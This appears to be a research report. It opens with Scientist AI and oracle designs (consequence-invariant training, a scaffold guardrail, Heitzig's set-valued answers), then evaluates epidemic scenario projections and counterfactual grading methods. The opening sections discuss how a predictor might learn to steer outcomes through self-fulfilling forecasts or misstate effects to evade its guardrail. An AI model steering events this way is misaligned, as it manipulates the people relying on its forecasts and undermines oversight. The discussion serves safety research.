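Bengio and colleagues also require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no signal may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its published answers cause. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. Developers comparing versions of a model may select by performance on the fixed dataset, but not by how often each version's public forecasts came true. They can add later events to a larger dataset for a future training run, as ordinary records.

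They illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. The published probability of an upward step becomes the true probability, as long as it is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could drive the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

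The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. In a mirror-image world, up and down are swapped. The starting assumptions make both worlds equally likely, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. If it pushes the number up at 4, it must push it down equally hard at −4, so it can't drive the number to 10 from every starting point. It could still drive the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors, and they concede that this requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

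### Treating publication as an action

The predictor must also answer questions about its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an intervention, and train the predictor to estimate how likely an event would be if the system published a given figure q.

In the earlier example, the chance of high deaths with schools open is 84% minus one-fifth of the published figure. The predictor should forecast a chance of about 67% if 84% is published, and 70% if 70% is published. Each is a conditional forecast in which the action is publishing a particular figure. The counterfactual oracle gives only one such forecast, for the case where nobody reads its forecast.

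Separate software, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a fixed point, a figure that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. Here that figure is 70%. If there are several fixed points, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. In the newspaper's bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published, a rule to pick the least harmful one would select 10%. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the figure with the smallest gap between forecast and result.

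The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event, and the predictor estimates its probability both if an answer is published and if none is. If publishing would raise that probability by more than a set amount, the system publishes nothing.

### What the safety theorem proves

A perfectly trained predictor would report the Bayesian posterior, but real training stops short of that. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, defined as one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. Their main theorem is

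P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Both R and C depend on grouping possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a group. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any group before training, and training could multiply that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

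The proof takes only a few lines if C is assumed to be finite, so how reassuring the theorem is depends on the values of C and R, which nobody can calculate in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to cause serious harm it would have to wrongly approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In reality, a predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation could make thousands of these mistakes as a result.

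They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never selects predictors for their effects. This is a good reason to expect that training won't favour dangerous predictors directly, but it could still favour them indirectly. Training favours capable, coherent predictors, and dangerous ones may be more common among those than among random predictors with the same loss.

The argument about coordination is also weaker for self-fulfilling forecasts than for long campaigns of deception. One published figure could start a bank run, and a few badly wrong answers from the predictor might be enough for the scaffold to publish it.

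The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors interacting. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were perfect, and that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions. Scientist AI is so far a detailed design with an argument for its safety. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling of records must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it, and they report no experiments with a trained predictor.

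### Which self-consistent answer should the oracle give?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this condition is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the oracle has described a situation different from hers.

In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. A high forecast attracts money and effort, while a low one drives them away. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be accurate if announced. The 0.8 is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast would set off a decline towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one a rise towards 0.9. If the oracle declines to answer, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success.

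The oracle decides the startup's future whichever of the three values it reports, and its grounds for choosing one don't come from the founder's question. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom for its own ends. He wants to remove the oracle's choice, but he doesn't object to the forecast having an influence, since people consult oracles to act on what they hear.

Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities. A founder who hears the set may act on any part of it, so he requires it to contain every probability that could result from her doing so, and no others. The oracle must report the smallest set that meets this condition, which the Knaster–Tarski theorem on order-preserving functions guarantees exists.

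One can build the set step by step, starting with 0.4, the chance of success if the oracle says nothing. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to 0.31, so 0.31 joins the set. Announcing 0.31, or both values together, would lead to further values, which also join the set, and the process continues until no new values appear. In Heitzig's model, the resulting set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated values up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because a process that starts at 0.4 never gets past the threshold at 0.8.

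Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest such set that includes 0.4 and all three fixed points, which here runs from 0.10 to 0.90. The table uses his formulas for how people respond to each announcement.

| What the oracle announces | Why it might announce this | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It declines to answer | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | It predicts the world in which nobody reads the answer | 0.31 |
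| 0 | It maximises its Brier score | 0.05 |
| 1 | It maximises its Brier score | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | A rule favours the fixed point with the best outcome | 0.90 |
| Smallest set, between 0.10 and 0.40 | Heitzig's main rule | 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | Heitzig's even-handed rule | 0.41 |

Announcing certain failure and announcing certain success have the same expected Brier loss, 0.05. An oracle that cared only about its score would have no reason to prefer the thriving company to the failed one.

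Heitzig's rules move this decision from the oracle to the people who write the rules. The startup's chance of success is nearly twice as high under the even-handed rule as under the main one. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between the rules is a real modelling decision. The founder also learns very little from the even-handed answer, since almost any startup has between a 10% and a 90% chance of success.

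The smallest answer is easier to interpret if the oracle may report only an unbroken range, a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and a range never provokes a response outside those that its individual values would provoke. Heitzig proves that the range then runs from the chance of success with no forecast to the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly asking the oracle and reacting to its answer. With the startup's numbers, this would be 0.1 to 0.4, though the startup doesn't quite meet these conditions because ambiguity itself unsettles the founder.

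He presents his method as a possible rule for Scientist AI's scaffold, and its advantage is that nobody needs to say which outcomes are good. But a founder would probably prefer a rule that selects 0.9, which is also true once announced and is much better for her. Such a rule uses the forecast to change the world, which designers of oracles hoped to avoid, though it does so openly and under human direction. Either way, the scaffold depends on truthful predictions of what would follow each possible announcement.

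### Could the predictor learn to steer anyway?

A model can do something in use that its training never rewarded. This is the generalisation route to steering described earlier. It applies to training on erased answers as well as on historical questions, because neither shows how the model will behave once people read its answers. Even without seeing an example, a capable model could work out that some answers make themselves come true.

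In the online discussion *Oracle paper*, a critic of the counterfactual oracle asks whether the design assumes that the AI will "play nice". The reply is that designers choose the oracle's reward, so they can define it to cover a single answer and nothing afterwards. This is a good reply if the oracle maximises the reward its designers chose. But it doesn't show that a trained neural network will pursue exactly that reward, and the critic is mostly worried about networks that don't.

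*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would be blind to all the effects of its predictions, that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and that researchers don't know how to structure training to make it more likely. On this view, a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that training on unread answers happens to produce this blindness. The counter-argument, from Hudson and Treutlein, is that steering takes an extra step of computation that such training never rewards.

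Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor that tried to steer events would have to give false answers, which training penalises. This reply is stronger for their system than it would be for an ordinary oracle, because their predictor doesn't choose what to publish and so can't simply pick the fixed point it favours. To make the scaffold publish a 90% chance of a bank run instead of 10%, the predictor would have to misstate either what publishing 10% would lead to or how much harm each announcement would do. Both would be factual errors, which the loss function penalises whatever the predictor's motive.

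But training can penalise these errors only if it includes questions about the effects of publication, and there is little evidence on such questions because the system publishes one figure and nobody observes what any other figure would have caused. Heitzig lists this among his open problems. The same weakness let an oracle lie about actions its reader didn't take, but here the untested options are announcements. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the dataset small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes in known ways. It is not known whether a predictor would generalise correctly from those cases to a national bank run.

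In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, learners often began to steer once the researchers copied the most successful ones. This supports part of the case for consequence-invariant training, since removing that kind of selection should help. But the learners were small, and the experiments didn't test whether a model that understands its situation would start to steer without any reward for it.

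Bengio and colleagues propose a test that trains many predictors and searches for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would support it only weakly, because the search might have missed them.

### Does a disinterested predictor still need conditional questions?

Even an honest predictor can be asked a question that has no good answer. In Hudson's intensive care example, no single forecast comes true, because any forecast above 70% triggers care that cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. A scaffold that publishes the forecast closest to the resulting risk would choose 70%, which is 20 percentage points too low, because a forecast of 71% would be 51 points too high. The patient would then get no extra care, just as with a score-maximising oracle.

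The guardrail might not prevent this. If doctors who hear no forecast also withhold the extra care, publishing 70% makes death no more likely than publishing nothing. A scaffold that put the patient's survival first could publish 71%, but its own calculations would show that figure to be false. If the doctors ask a conditional question instead, the predictor can give them the risk with and without extra care. Both answers are true, and the scaffold doesn't have to choose which forecast to publish.

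The founder would also do better to ask what her chances are if investors provide the full amount she needs, and if they provide half. Once the question fixes the money and the effort, the forecast has little left to influence. Heitzig proves that when the answer doesn't affect the outcome at all, his set shrinks to a single ordinary probability. Conditional questions can therefore remove the problem of several fixed points, and the founder also learns from them what she could change.

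A disinterested predictor also helps when people will react in ways that no question can list. A health agency could ask it how likely high deaths would be with schools open if the agency published each of several different figures. If the answers barely differ, the conditional forecast is close to forecast-invariant and the agency can publish it. If they differ a lot, the agency has to add people's behaviour to the condition or rely on the scaffold to find a fixed point, a figure that stays accurate once published.

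Competition between predictors or occasional random decisions can make honest answers to conditional questions score best, even if a predictor has a stake in the outcome. A predictor with no stake would need neither, since it would have no reason to disparage one action to be scored on another. But a minister couldn't tell from its track record that it had no stake, because its forecasts for the actions she rejected would still be untested. A second predictor, or a few random choices among policies she finds acceptable, would give her some evidence. She should keep at least one of these checks even if she trusts how the developer trained the system.

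## How well have epidemic scenario projections held up?

Epidemic modellers have answered conditional questions for governments for years, and some have later checked their answers. One of the largest records comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of academic and government modellers that began in December 2020 and had published nearly 1.8 million projections by November 2022. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) compared these projections with what happened in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. Many of these researchers ran the hub or supplied its models, so this is a self-assessment, though a fairly candid one.

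### How the US hub works

Modellers turned to scenarios because ordinary epidemic forecasts are rarely reliable for more than a few weeks. After that, the numbers depend on new variants, government policy and people's behaviour, which nobody can predict well. Even four weeks can be too long when case numbers are changing quickly. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in the worst week of 2022–23, the combined forecast's four-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the outcome in only 15% of US states and territories. But an agency ordering vaccines or planning hospital staffing needs figures months ahead. A scenario projection provides them by assuming values for some of the unpredictable factors.

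Each round of projections starts with discussions between the hub's coordinators, health officials and modelling teams. They usually choose two assumptions to vary, called scenario axes, and set two levels for each, making four scenarios. In September 2021, for example, the axes were whether the vaccination programme would include children aged 5 to 11 and whether a new variant would appear. Four to nine teams then independently project weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario for 3 to 12 months ahead. The hub sets some common assumptions, such as how well the vaccines work, and leaves the rest to the teams.

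The hub then combines the teams' probability distributions into one, called an ensemble, by averaging their probabilities. Suppose one team's 95% interval for weekly admissions is 400 to 600 and another's is 1,400 to 1,600. In the ensemble, each team's range gets half the probability, which preserves their disagreement, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 400 to 1,600. Averaging the ends of the intervals would give 900 to 1,100, a range that both teams consider very unlikely. Since its fourth round, the hub has dropped the highest and lowest of the teams' probabilities at each point before averaging, which narrows the result somewhat.

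*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes scenario axes that describe interventions, which a decision maker controls, from axes that describe uncertainties, which nobody controls. Of the hub's first 17 rounds, three varied only interventions, six varied both an intervention and an uncertainty, and eight varied only uncertainties. In the nine rounds that varied an intervention, modellers answered the kind of question this report recommends asking an oracle.

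It can be hard to distinguish an intervention from an uncertainty. Runge and colleagues treat vaccination as an intervention in the first four rounds, when agencies were deciding how to allocate scarce doses. Runge and colleagues mostly treat adult uptake as an uncertainty from May 2021, because agencies seemed resigned to whatever people chose. Officials can also only partly control whether vaccination reaches 80%, so they can't use a projection for that scenario to work out what a particular campaign would achieve.

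### Did the assumptions hold?

The designers usually tried to choose two levels that would bracket the true value. If two scenarios assumed that vaccination would reach 70% and 80%, a true figure of 76% would be a success. By November 2022 the hub had completed 16 rounds and released 14. It used one of the others for practice and cancelled the other when the Omicron variant made it obsolete. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 axes from the released rounds against later data, and 14 of them bracketed the true value. Where the scenarios specified vaccination over time, an axis passed this test if the true figure lay between the two levels in at least half of the weeks.

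This is a good record, but it leaves out some of the most important assumptions. Howerton and colleagues couldn't check assumptions about how far people complied with distancing and masking rules, or how well hypothetical later variants evaded immunity, because they found no adequate data on either. They could check vaccine uptake more easily, but it was often hard to predict. It was higher than both scenarios assumed in one round and lower than both in another.

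Assumptions that the designers hadn't thought to vary caused more trouble. Unforeseen variants invalidated scenarios in 7 of the 14 released rounds, on average 22 weeks (median 16) into the projection period. The hub also took an average of five weeks to publish projections once the scenarios were finished, which used up part of the time before the next variant.

After Omicron, the hub sensibly gave each round an axis for new variants that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues counted these rounds as valid throughout, but they had no data to check the assumptions about variants. The later rounds therefore counted as valid for longer partly because nobody could show the scenarios were wrong.

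### Scoring the weeks that came close

A projection can be wrong for two reasons. The first is scenario deviation, the gap between the conditions a scenario assumed and those that occurred. The second is model miscalibration, the error a model would make even if its scenario had come true exactly. In the earlier booster example, the difference between 900 projected admissions and 1,400 actual ones could come from either or both. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) sets out a framework for separating them, but Howerton and colleagues took a simpler approach and scored only the projections whose assumptions came close to reality.

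They called these "plausible scenario-weeks", where a scenario-week is one scenario's projection for one week. They first discarded the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unforeseen variant had reached 50% of national infections. For each round, they then kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the recorded vaccination coverage and to published estimates of the variants' properties. If the data didn't show which of two scenarios was closer, they kept both and weighted them equally. They ended up with 292 weeks, 173 of which had two plausible scenarios. The plausible scenario-weeks made up 31% of all scenario-weeks.

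The projections were scored with the weighted interval score, which suits predictions given as ranges. For a single 95% interval, the penalty is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If 1,250 people are admitted to hospital, an interval of 800 to 1,200 has a penalty of 400 + 40 × 50 = 2,400, while an interval of 600 to 1,400 has a penalty of 800. The full score combines the penalties for 11 intervals with the error of the median.

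The table gives the main results. In the last two rows, a figure below 1 means the ensemble had a lower penalty than the alternative.

| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's penalty relative to a naive model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
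| Ensemble's penalty relative to four-week-ahead forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Pooling the teams' projections clearly helped. A typical team's 95% intervals missed the observed value more than half the time, while the ensemble's missed it about a fifth of the time. The ensemble also ranked among the top three performers in 39 of 42 comparisons (three outcomes in each of 14 rounds). But a 95% interval should miss only a twentieth of the time, so the paper's description of coverage as "near target levels" is generous. These results also cover only the weeks in which the scenarios' assumptions were closest to the truth.

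The naive model extends the current level indefinitely, so it is not hard to beat over several months. The four-week-ahead forecasts come from a separate hub that publishes new forecasts every week. They are a demanding comparison because a forecast for December can use data from November, while the scenario projection may date from June. An agency planning in June couldn't have had the November forecast. The result therefore shows how much accuracy falls over the longer horizon, but not that officials should have used forecasts instead.

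### Missing the rises

Howerton and colleagues also checked whether the projections got the direction of change right. They classified each two-week change as rising, falling or roughly flat, with cut-offs that classed about a third of the real changes as flat. The ensemble's median and the four-week forecasts were each right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Rises matter most to a health service, but the ensemble's median identified only 24% of them, whereas random guessing would have identified a third. When the median did show a rise, it was right 45% of the time, so the ensemble's warnings had some value, but there were too few of them.

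Pooling is part of the explanation. If one team expects a wave to peak in December and another expects it in February, the pooled median can stay nearly flat all winter. Using the 95th percentile of the projections instead would have caught 46% of the rises, but with more false alarms. The median showed a fall in 23% of real rises.

### Good assumptions, bad projections

The quality of the assumptions was a poor guide to the quality of the projections, as four groups of rounds illustrate.

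| Rounds | Assumptions that could be checked | Performance of the projections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7, Delta, mid-2021 | Bracketed Delta's transmissibility in both rounds, vaccination only in round 6 | Worst of any period, missing the wave's timing and size |
| 11 and 12, first Omicron wave, winter 2021–22 | All bracketed | Very good, beating the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions |
| 13, waning immunity, March 2022 | Bracketed | Poor on every measure |
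| 14 to 16, boosters and new variants, from June 2022 | Bracketed vaccination only in round 14 | Good overall, roughly right about the size of waves but less so about their timing |

For Delta, the likely causes were factors on neither axis. Vaccine protection waned faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in more than its transmissibility, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. In round 13, the teams agreed on the average duration of immunity, but some models were very sensitive to exactly how immunity declined. So a scenario can match reality on everything it specifies and still omit whatever determines the outcome.

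The Omicron rounds had several advantages. They covered only three months, data from South Africa had already shown roughly how the variant behaved, and Omicron infected people so easily despite prior immunity that differences between places mattered less.

Howerton and colleagues tested whether projections with more realistic assumptions were more accurate. If the models were well calibrated, the plausible scenario-weeks should have scored better than the other scenarios, and better than projections that continued after an unforeseen variant emerged. The plausible scenario-weeks scored best in only 24 of the 42 comparisons, or 57%. Some of those 24 results could be due to chance, since most rounds had only four scenarios and half of them had two that counted as plausible.

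The paper suggests that in the other 43%, the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. For example, suppose a model overestimates how quickly vaccine protection fades, and so projects too many admissions. Under a scenario that assumes more people get vaccinated than really do, the model will project fewer admissions, and the two errors may cancel out. The less realistic scenario then gets the better score, and anyone who judged the model by that score would trust it too much.

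The assumptions still mattered. Leaving out the weeks after an unforeseen variant appeared gave equal or better scores in 64 of 84 comparisons, though partly because the remaining weeks were closer to the projection date and so easier to predict.

Howerton and colleagues also admit that picking the plausible scenarios afterwards can "tip the scales" in the projections' favour. The hub's teams made four sets of projections and the evaluators scored the one or two whose assumptions best matched later data, whereas the forecasters had to commit to a single forecast. The advantage is limited because the evaluators didn't select projections for their accuracy. But officials reading the projections in June didn't know which scenario would turn out to be plausible, so the scores overstate how much they could have learned about the future.

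### Combining the scenarios

*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) combines all four scenarios instead of choosing one. The hub already combines the teams' projections within each scenario, and the Ensemble² method then takes the median across scenarios at each point of the distribution. If the four scenarios' median projections for a week are 500, 700, 900 and 1,300 admissions, the combined median is 800, halfway between the middle two.

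Bay and colleagues combined the four scenarios' projections in each of ten rounds. In round 12, the combined 95% intervals contained 94% of outcomes. Across the ten rounds, the version built on the hub's main ensemble was generally well calibrated, except in the two Delta rounds, when even the pessimistic scenarios were too low. The combination did better than each of the four scenarios alone in three rounds and was usually not far behind the best one. Its error penalty on projections of deaths was still around 40% higher than that of the four-week forecasts.

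This is a fairer test of what readers knew at the time, though not completely fair, because Bay and colleagues also discarded the weeks after unforeseen variants emerged. It also tests something different, because combining the scenarios in this way implicitly treats them as equally likely and turns four conditional projections into one unconditional forecast. Runge and colleagues accept that scenarios can form a forecast if the designers cover the main uncertainties and weight each scenario by its likelihood. But when a scenario axis is a decision, such as whether to vaccinate children, the combined forecast includes a guess about what officials will decide. If officials read the forecast before deciding, it can be self-affecting, which conditional questions are meant to prevent. Bay and colleagues recommend excluding or reweighting scenarios included only to compare policies.

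The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which began in March 2022, changed what it collected from its teams. It borrowed the US hub's methods to help the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control plan for the longer term (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024, *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*). In each round, six teams projected the next year for up to 32 countries. The four scenarios in the second round varied whether an autumn booster campaign covered everyone over 60 or all adults, and whether vaccine effectiveness was optimistic or pessimistic.

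From mid-2022, the hub asked each team for up to 100 simulated epidemics per scenario instead of a separate probability distribution for each week. Whole simulations make it easy to work out how large a peak will be and how many cases will accumulate over a year, which is impossible from weekly distributions because they don't show which high weeks belong to the same epidemic. In results for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, 10% of the 5,920 simulations had a higher total than the year before.

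Sherratt and colleagues could also update old projections without having the teams rerun their models. Each week they compared every simulation with the data available and gave more weight to those with smaller errors. The weighting usually preserved most of the range of possible outcomes, but sometimes ruled out certain shapes of epidemic. They weighted simulations from all four scenarios together, so a simulation from an unrealistic scenario could gain weight if its errors happened to cancel out.

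### More recent seasons

Later evaluations have found similar problems with timing. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) projected between a 31% fall and a 55% rise in hospital admissions for the three diseases, depending on variants and vaccination. The projections captured the combined winter peak but missed COVID-19's several waves.

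*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports on a US hub round from spring 2024. Nine teams made projections for six scenarios, which combined three possible vaccine recommendations with two rates at which the virus would evolve to escape immunity. The projections for all six put the main peak between December and mid-January. In fact, there was a large wave in August and a smaller one in January. The scenarios assumed that the virus would escape immunity at a steady rate over the year, but the variant that spread in summer was good at evading immunity and the one that followed in winter was much worse at it. Varying the rate across scenarios didn't help, because none of them allowed for this pattern.

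The 95% intervals for weekly deaths still contained close to 95% of outcomes under the US policy of recommending vaccines for everyone. But the intervals were wide. With fast immune escape, the one for total deaths over the year ran from 17,000 to 98,000. Loo and colleagues couldn't properly check the projections for hospital admissions because too few hospitals reported data between May and November 2024.

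The following year, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published two scenarios, with and without a new variant that could partly evade immunity. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the projections put the peak within about a week of the true date but overestimated its size. No such variant had become widespread by May 2026, but that doesn't explain the overestimate, because one of the scenarios assumed no new variant. CDC suggests that a large summer wave had left more people immune, that infections were milder because of the virus itself or people's accumulated immunity, or that hospitals were testing and reporting less.

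The agency had also predicted that the combined peak in admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (another respiratory virus) would be within 20% of the previous winter's. This was correct, as the peak was 16.6 admissions per 100,000 people, compared with 19.5 the winter before. But the agency made a large error on COVID-19, expecting a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's when the actual peak was less than half as high.

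The US hub has run influenza scenarios since 2022, varying the dominant strain and vaccine coverage. Lessler and Viboud (*Scenario Modeling Hub*, 2024) wrote that the evaluation of the 2023–24 round was still in progress. They also planned to test teams on a simulated pandemic, where the organisers would know its true course and could control how people behaved.

### The difference between two policies

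An official choosing between policies mostly needs to know how much difference the choice would make. Howerton and colleagues scored the projected numbers of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but didn't assess whether the projected differences between scenarios were right. Those differences affected policy, since two of the hub's rounds informed the 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages.

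Loo and colleagues argue that their projections are mainly useful for comparing policies. They estimated that, if immune escape was fast, recommending vaccines for everyone instead of only high-risk groups would prevent a further 28,000 hospital admissions (95% interval 13,000 to 43,000). They expect the relative differences between policies to remain valid even though the projected timing was wrong.

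This is reasonable for errors that affect both scenarios equally. If a model projects 1,400 admissions under one policy and 900 under another, and both figures are 20% too high, the second policy still cuts admissions by 36%. But some errors change the projected effect of the policy. The projections assumed that vaccines would arrive on 1 September, ahead of the main wave. The wave actually peaked in August, and many people gained immunity from infection before they could get the new vaccine. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have overestimated the vaccine's benefits. The size of any overestimate can't be determined from the season's death figures, because they come from a single policy.

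## How can a projection be graded when its scenario never happened?

If health authorities recommended vaccines for everyone in a given season, we can't observe how many people would have died under a narrower policy. To grade a projection for the narrower policy, we have to estimate that number. Emily Howerton and Justin Lessler, who both worked on the US hub's evaluation, compare three ways of doing this in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*.

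Evaluators mainly want to measure model miscalibration, because officials choose between policies by comparing scenarios and need to know how wrong the model is about each one. Scenario deviation makes miscalibration hard to measure.

### Two errors that can cancel

Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions if vaccination coverage reaches 50%. Coverage reaches only 40%, and hospitals admit 100,000 people, so the projection looks perfect. But if 50% coverage would have cut admissions to 80,000, the projection was 20,000 too high, and the shortfall in vaccination happened to add the same number.

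To write this as an equation, let P(c) be the projected admissions at coverage c, and T(c) the number that would really occur. If the scenario assumed coverage a and the country reached coverage r, then

P(a) − T(r) = [P(a) − T(a)] + [T(a) − T(r)].

The left side is the visible error. The first bracket is the miscalibration, and the second is the effect of the scenario deviation. In the example, the visible error is zero because the brackets are +20,000 and −20,000. Howerton and Lessler recommend also adding the absolute values of the two errors, which gives 40,000. The two errors can also have the same sign. If coverage had reached 60% and hospitals had admitted 65,000 people, the visible error would have been 35,000, with 20,000 from miscalibration and 15,000 from the scenario deviation.

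Nobody observes T(a), and the visible error is the same whatever its value. If vaccination had no effect, T(50%) would be 100,000 and the model's projection would be exactly right. To separate the two errors, an evaluator has to know how much difference ten percentage points of coverage make, which is often what officials wanted the model to estimate.

Rerunning the model at 40% coverage helps to grade the projection, but isn't enough on its own. Two models could both turn out 20,000 too high when their owners rerun them at that level.

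| | Admissions at 40% coverage | Admissions at 50% coverage | Admissions prevented by the extra coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Model A | 120,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Model B | 120,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

At 50% coverage, model A's projection is still 20,000 too high and model B's is exactly right. Yet model A is the better guide to whether a vaccination campaign is worth its cost, because model B projects twice the actual benefit. An evaluation should therefore grade the projected difference between scenarios as well as each scenario's total.

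### Three ways to estimate the hidden error

The simplest method is to score only the scenarios that came close to happening. Howerton and colleagues did this, scoring 31% of the US hub's scenario-weeks. The method assumes that the remaining gap between scenario and reality makes no real difference to the outcome. Evaluators who accept a wide gap blame the model for errors that came from the scenario, but if they require a narrow one, they may have nothing left to score. They also learn little about the scenarios they leave out, since a model that does well at 40% coverage may do badly at 70%.

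Howerton and Lessler propose two alternatives that use differences between places. One is to rerun each model with the vaccination coverage that each US state actually reached, which varies from state to state. Evaluators subtract the observed admissions from the new projections, which leaves an error for each state without any scenario deviation. They then fit a curve of error against coverage across the states and use it to estimate the errors at the coverage levels the scenarios assumed.

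For this to work, the coverage a state reaches must be unrelated to the model's error there. If a model does worst in rural states, and those states also have the lowest coverage, the rural error will look like an effect of low coverage. The modellers must also rerun their models without using anything they have learned since, although they have an incentive to look good. Howerton and Lessler suggest that each team could prepare a simple stand-in for its model beforehand that would give the model's projection at any level of coverage.

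The other alternative is to estimate the missing outcomes. Evaluators fit a statistical model that predicts each state's actual admissions from its coverage and other characteristics. They then use the model to estimate how many admissions each state would have had at 30% or 50% coverage, and compare the original projections with these estimates. This requires no reruns, but the statistical model must have roughly the right shape and include whatever influences both coverage and admissions. The method also works better for a simple total, such as a season's admissions, than for the week-by-week course of an epidemic.

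### A test on simulated epidemics

Howerton and Lessler tested all three methods on 50 simulated locations, where they could calculate what would have happened under any scenario. In each location, an infected person would infect between two and three others if nobody was immune. Real coverage was a random value between 30% and 50%. Ten models, each with its own errors about how fast the disease spread, projected the size of the outbreak at 30% and at 50% coverage.

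Scoring near misses gave biased estimates of the models' errors in both scenarios, and the bias was larger in locations where coverage was further from the scenario. Coverage was never more than ten points from the nearer scenario, and on average only five.

A textbook epidemic model shows why a five-point difference in vaccination coverage can matter. If each case would infect 2.5 others in a population with no immunity, the outbreak reaches 71.3% of unvaccinated people at 30% coverage and 65.5% at 35%. A perfect projection for 30% coverage therefore looks almost 6 points too high in a location that reached 35%, and a perfect projection for 50% looks 12 points too low in a location that reached 45%. An evaluator who combined these results would conclude that a perfect model had greatly exaggerated the benefit of vaccination.

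The other two methods came much closer to the models' true average errors. Howerton and Lessler also checked whether each method recovered the whole spread of errors across locations, for each of the ten models in both scenarios. A statistical test found no significant difference from the true spread in 14 of the 20 comparisons when the models were rerun, and in 10 when the outcomes were estimated. The estimates went wrong mainly at low coverage in places where the disease spread fastest. The statistical curve had the wrong shape there, whereas the epidemic models already had the right kind of curve built in.

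These results come from very favourable conditions. The fitted curves could use each location's true rate of spread, which no real evaluator would know. Without it, the range of errors calculated from the estimated outcomes was far too wide, though the rerun method was barely affected. The reruns were also honest and exact by construction, coverage was random, and no model left out a major part of how the disease spread. Six failures in 20 under these conditions suggest that evaluators should trust a real-world estimate of the average error more than an estimate of the full range of errors.

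Howerton and Lessler nevertheless prefer to estimate the outcomes in most real cases, because this approach doesn't depend on honest reruns and can use established methods of causal inference. They would rerun the models when the outcome responds to coverage in a way that a statistical curve is likely to miss, as with herd immunity, and would ideally do both. They would score near misses only as a last resort, for example when a scenario axis has no natural numerical scale.

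They also advise designers to plan the evaluation before anyone makes a projection. Each assumption should concern something that can be measured afterwards, preferably on a continuous scale, and that varies enough between places to allow a comparison. The US hub's assumptions about compliance with distancing rules would have failed this test for lack of data.

### What climate scientists did with one planet

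Climate scientists have done something similar to estimating the outcomes of scenarios that never happened, even though they have only one Earth to observe. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. Each depended on a guess about future forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors. In eight of the 17, the assumed forcing was clearly too strong or too weak.

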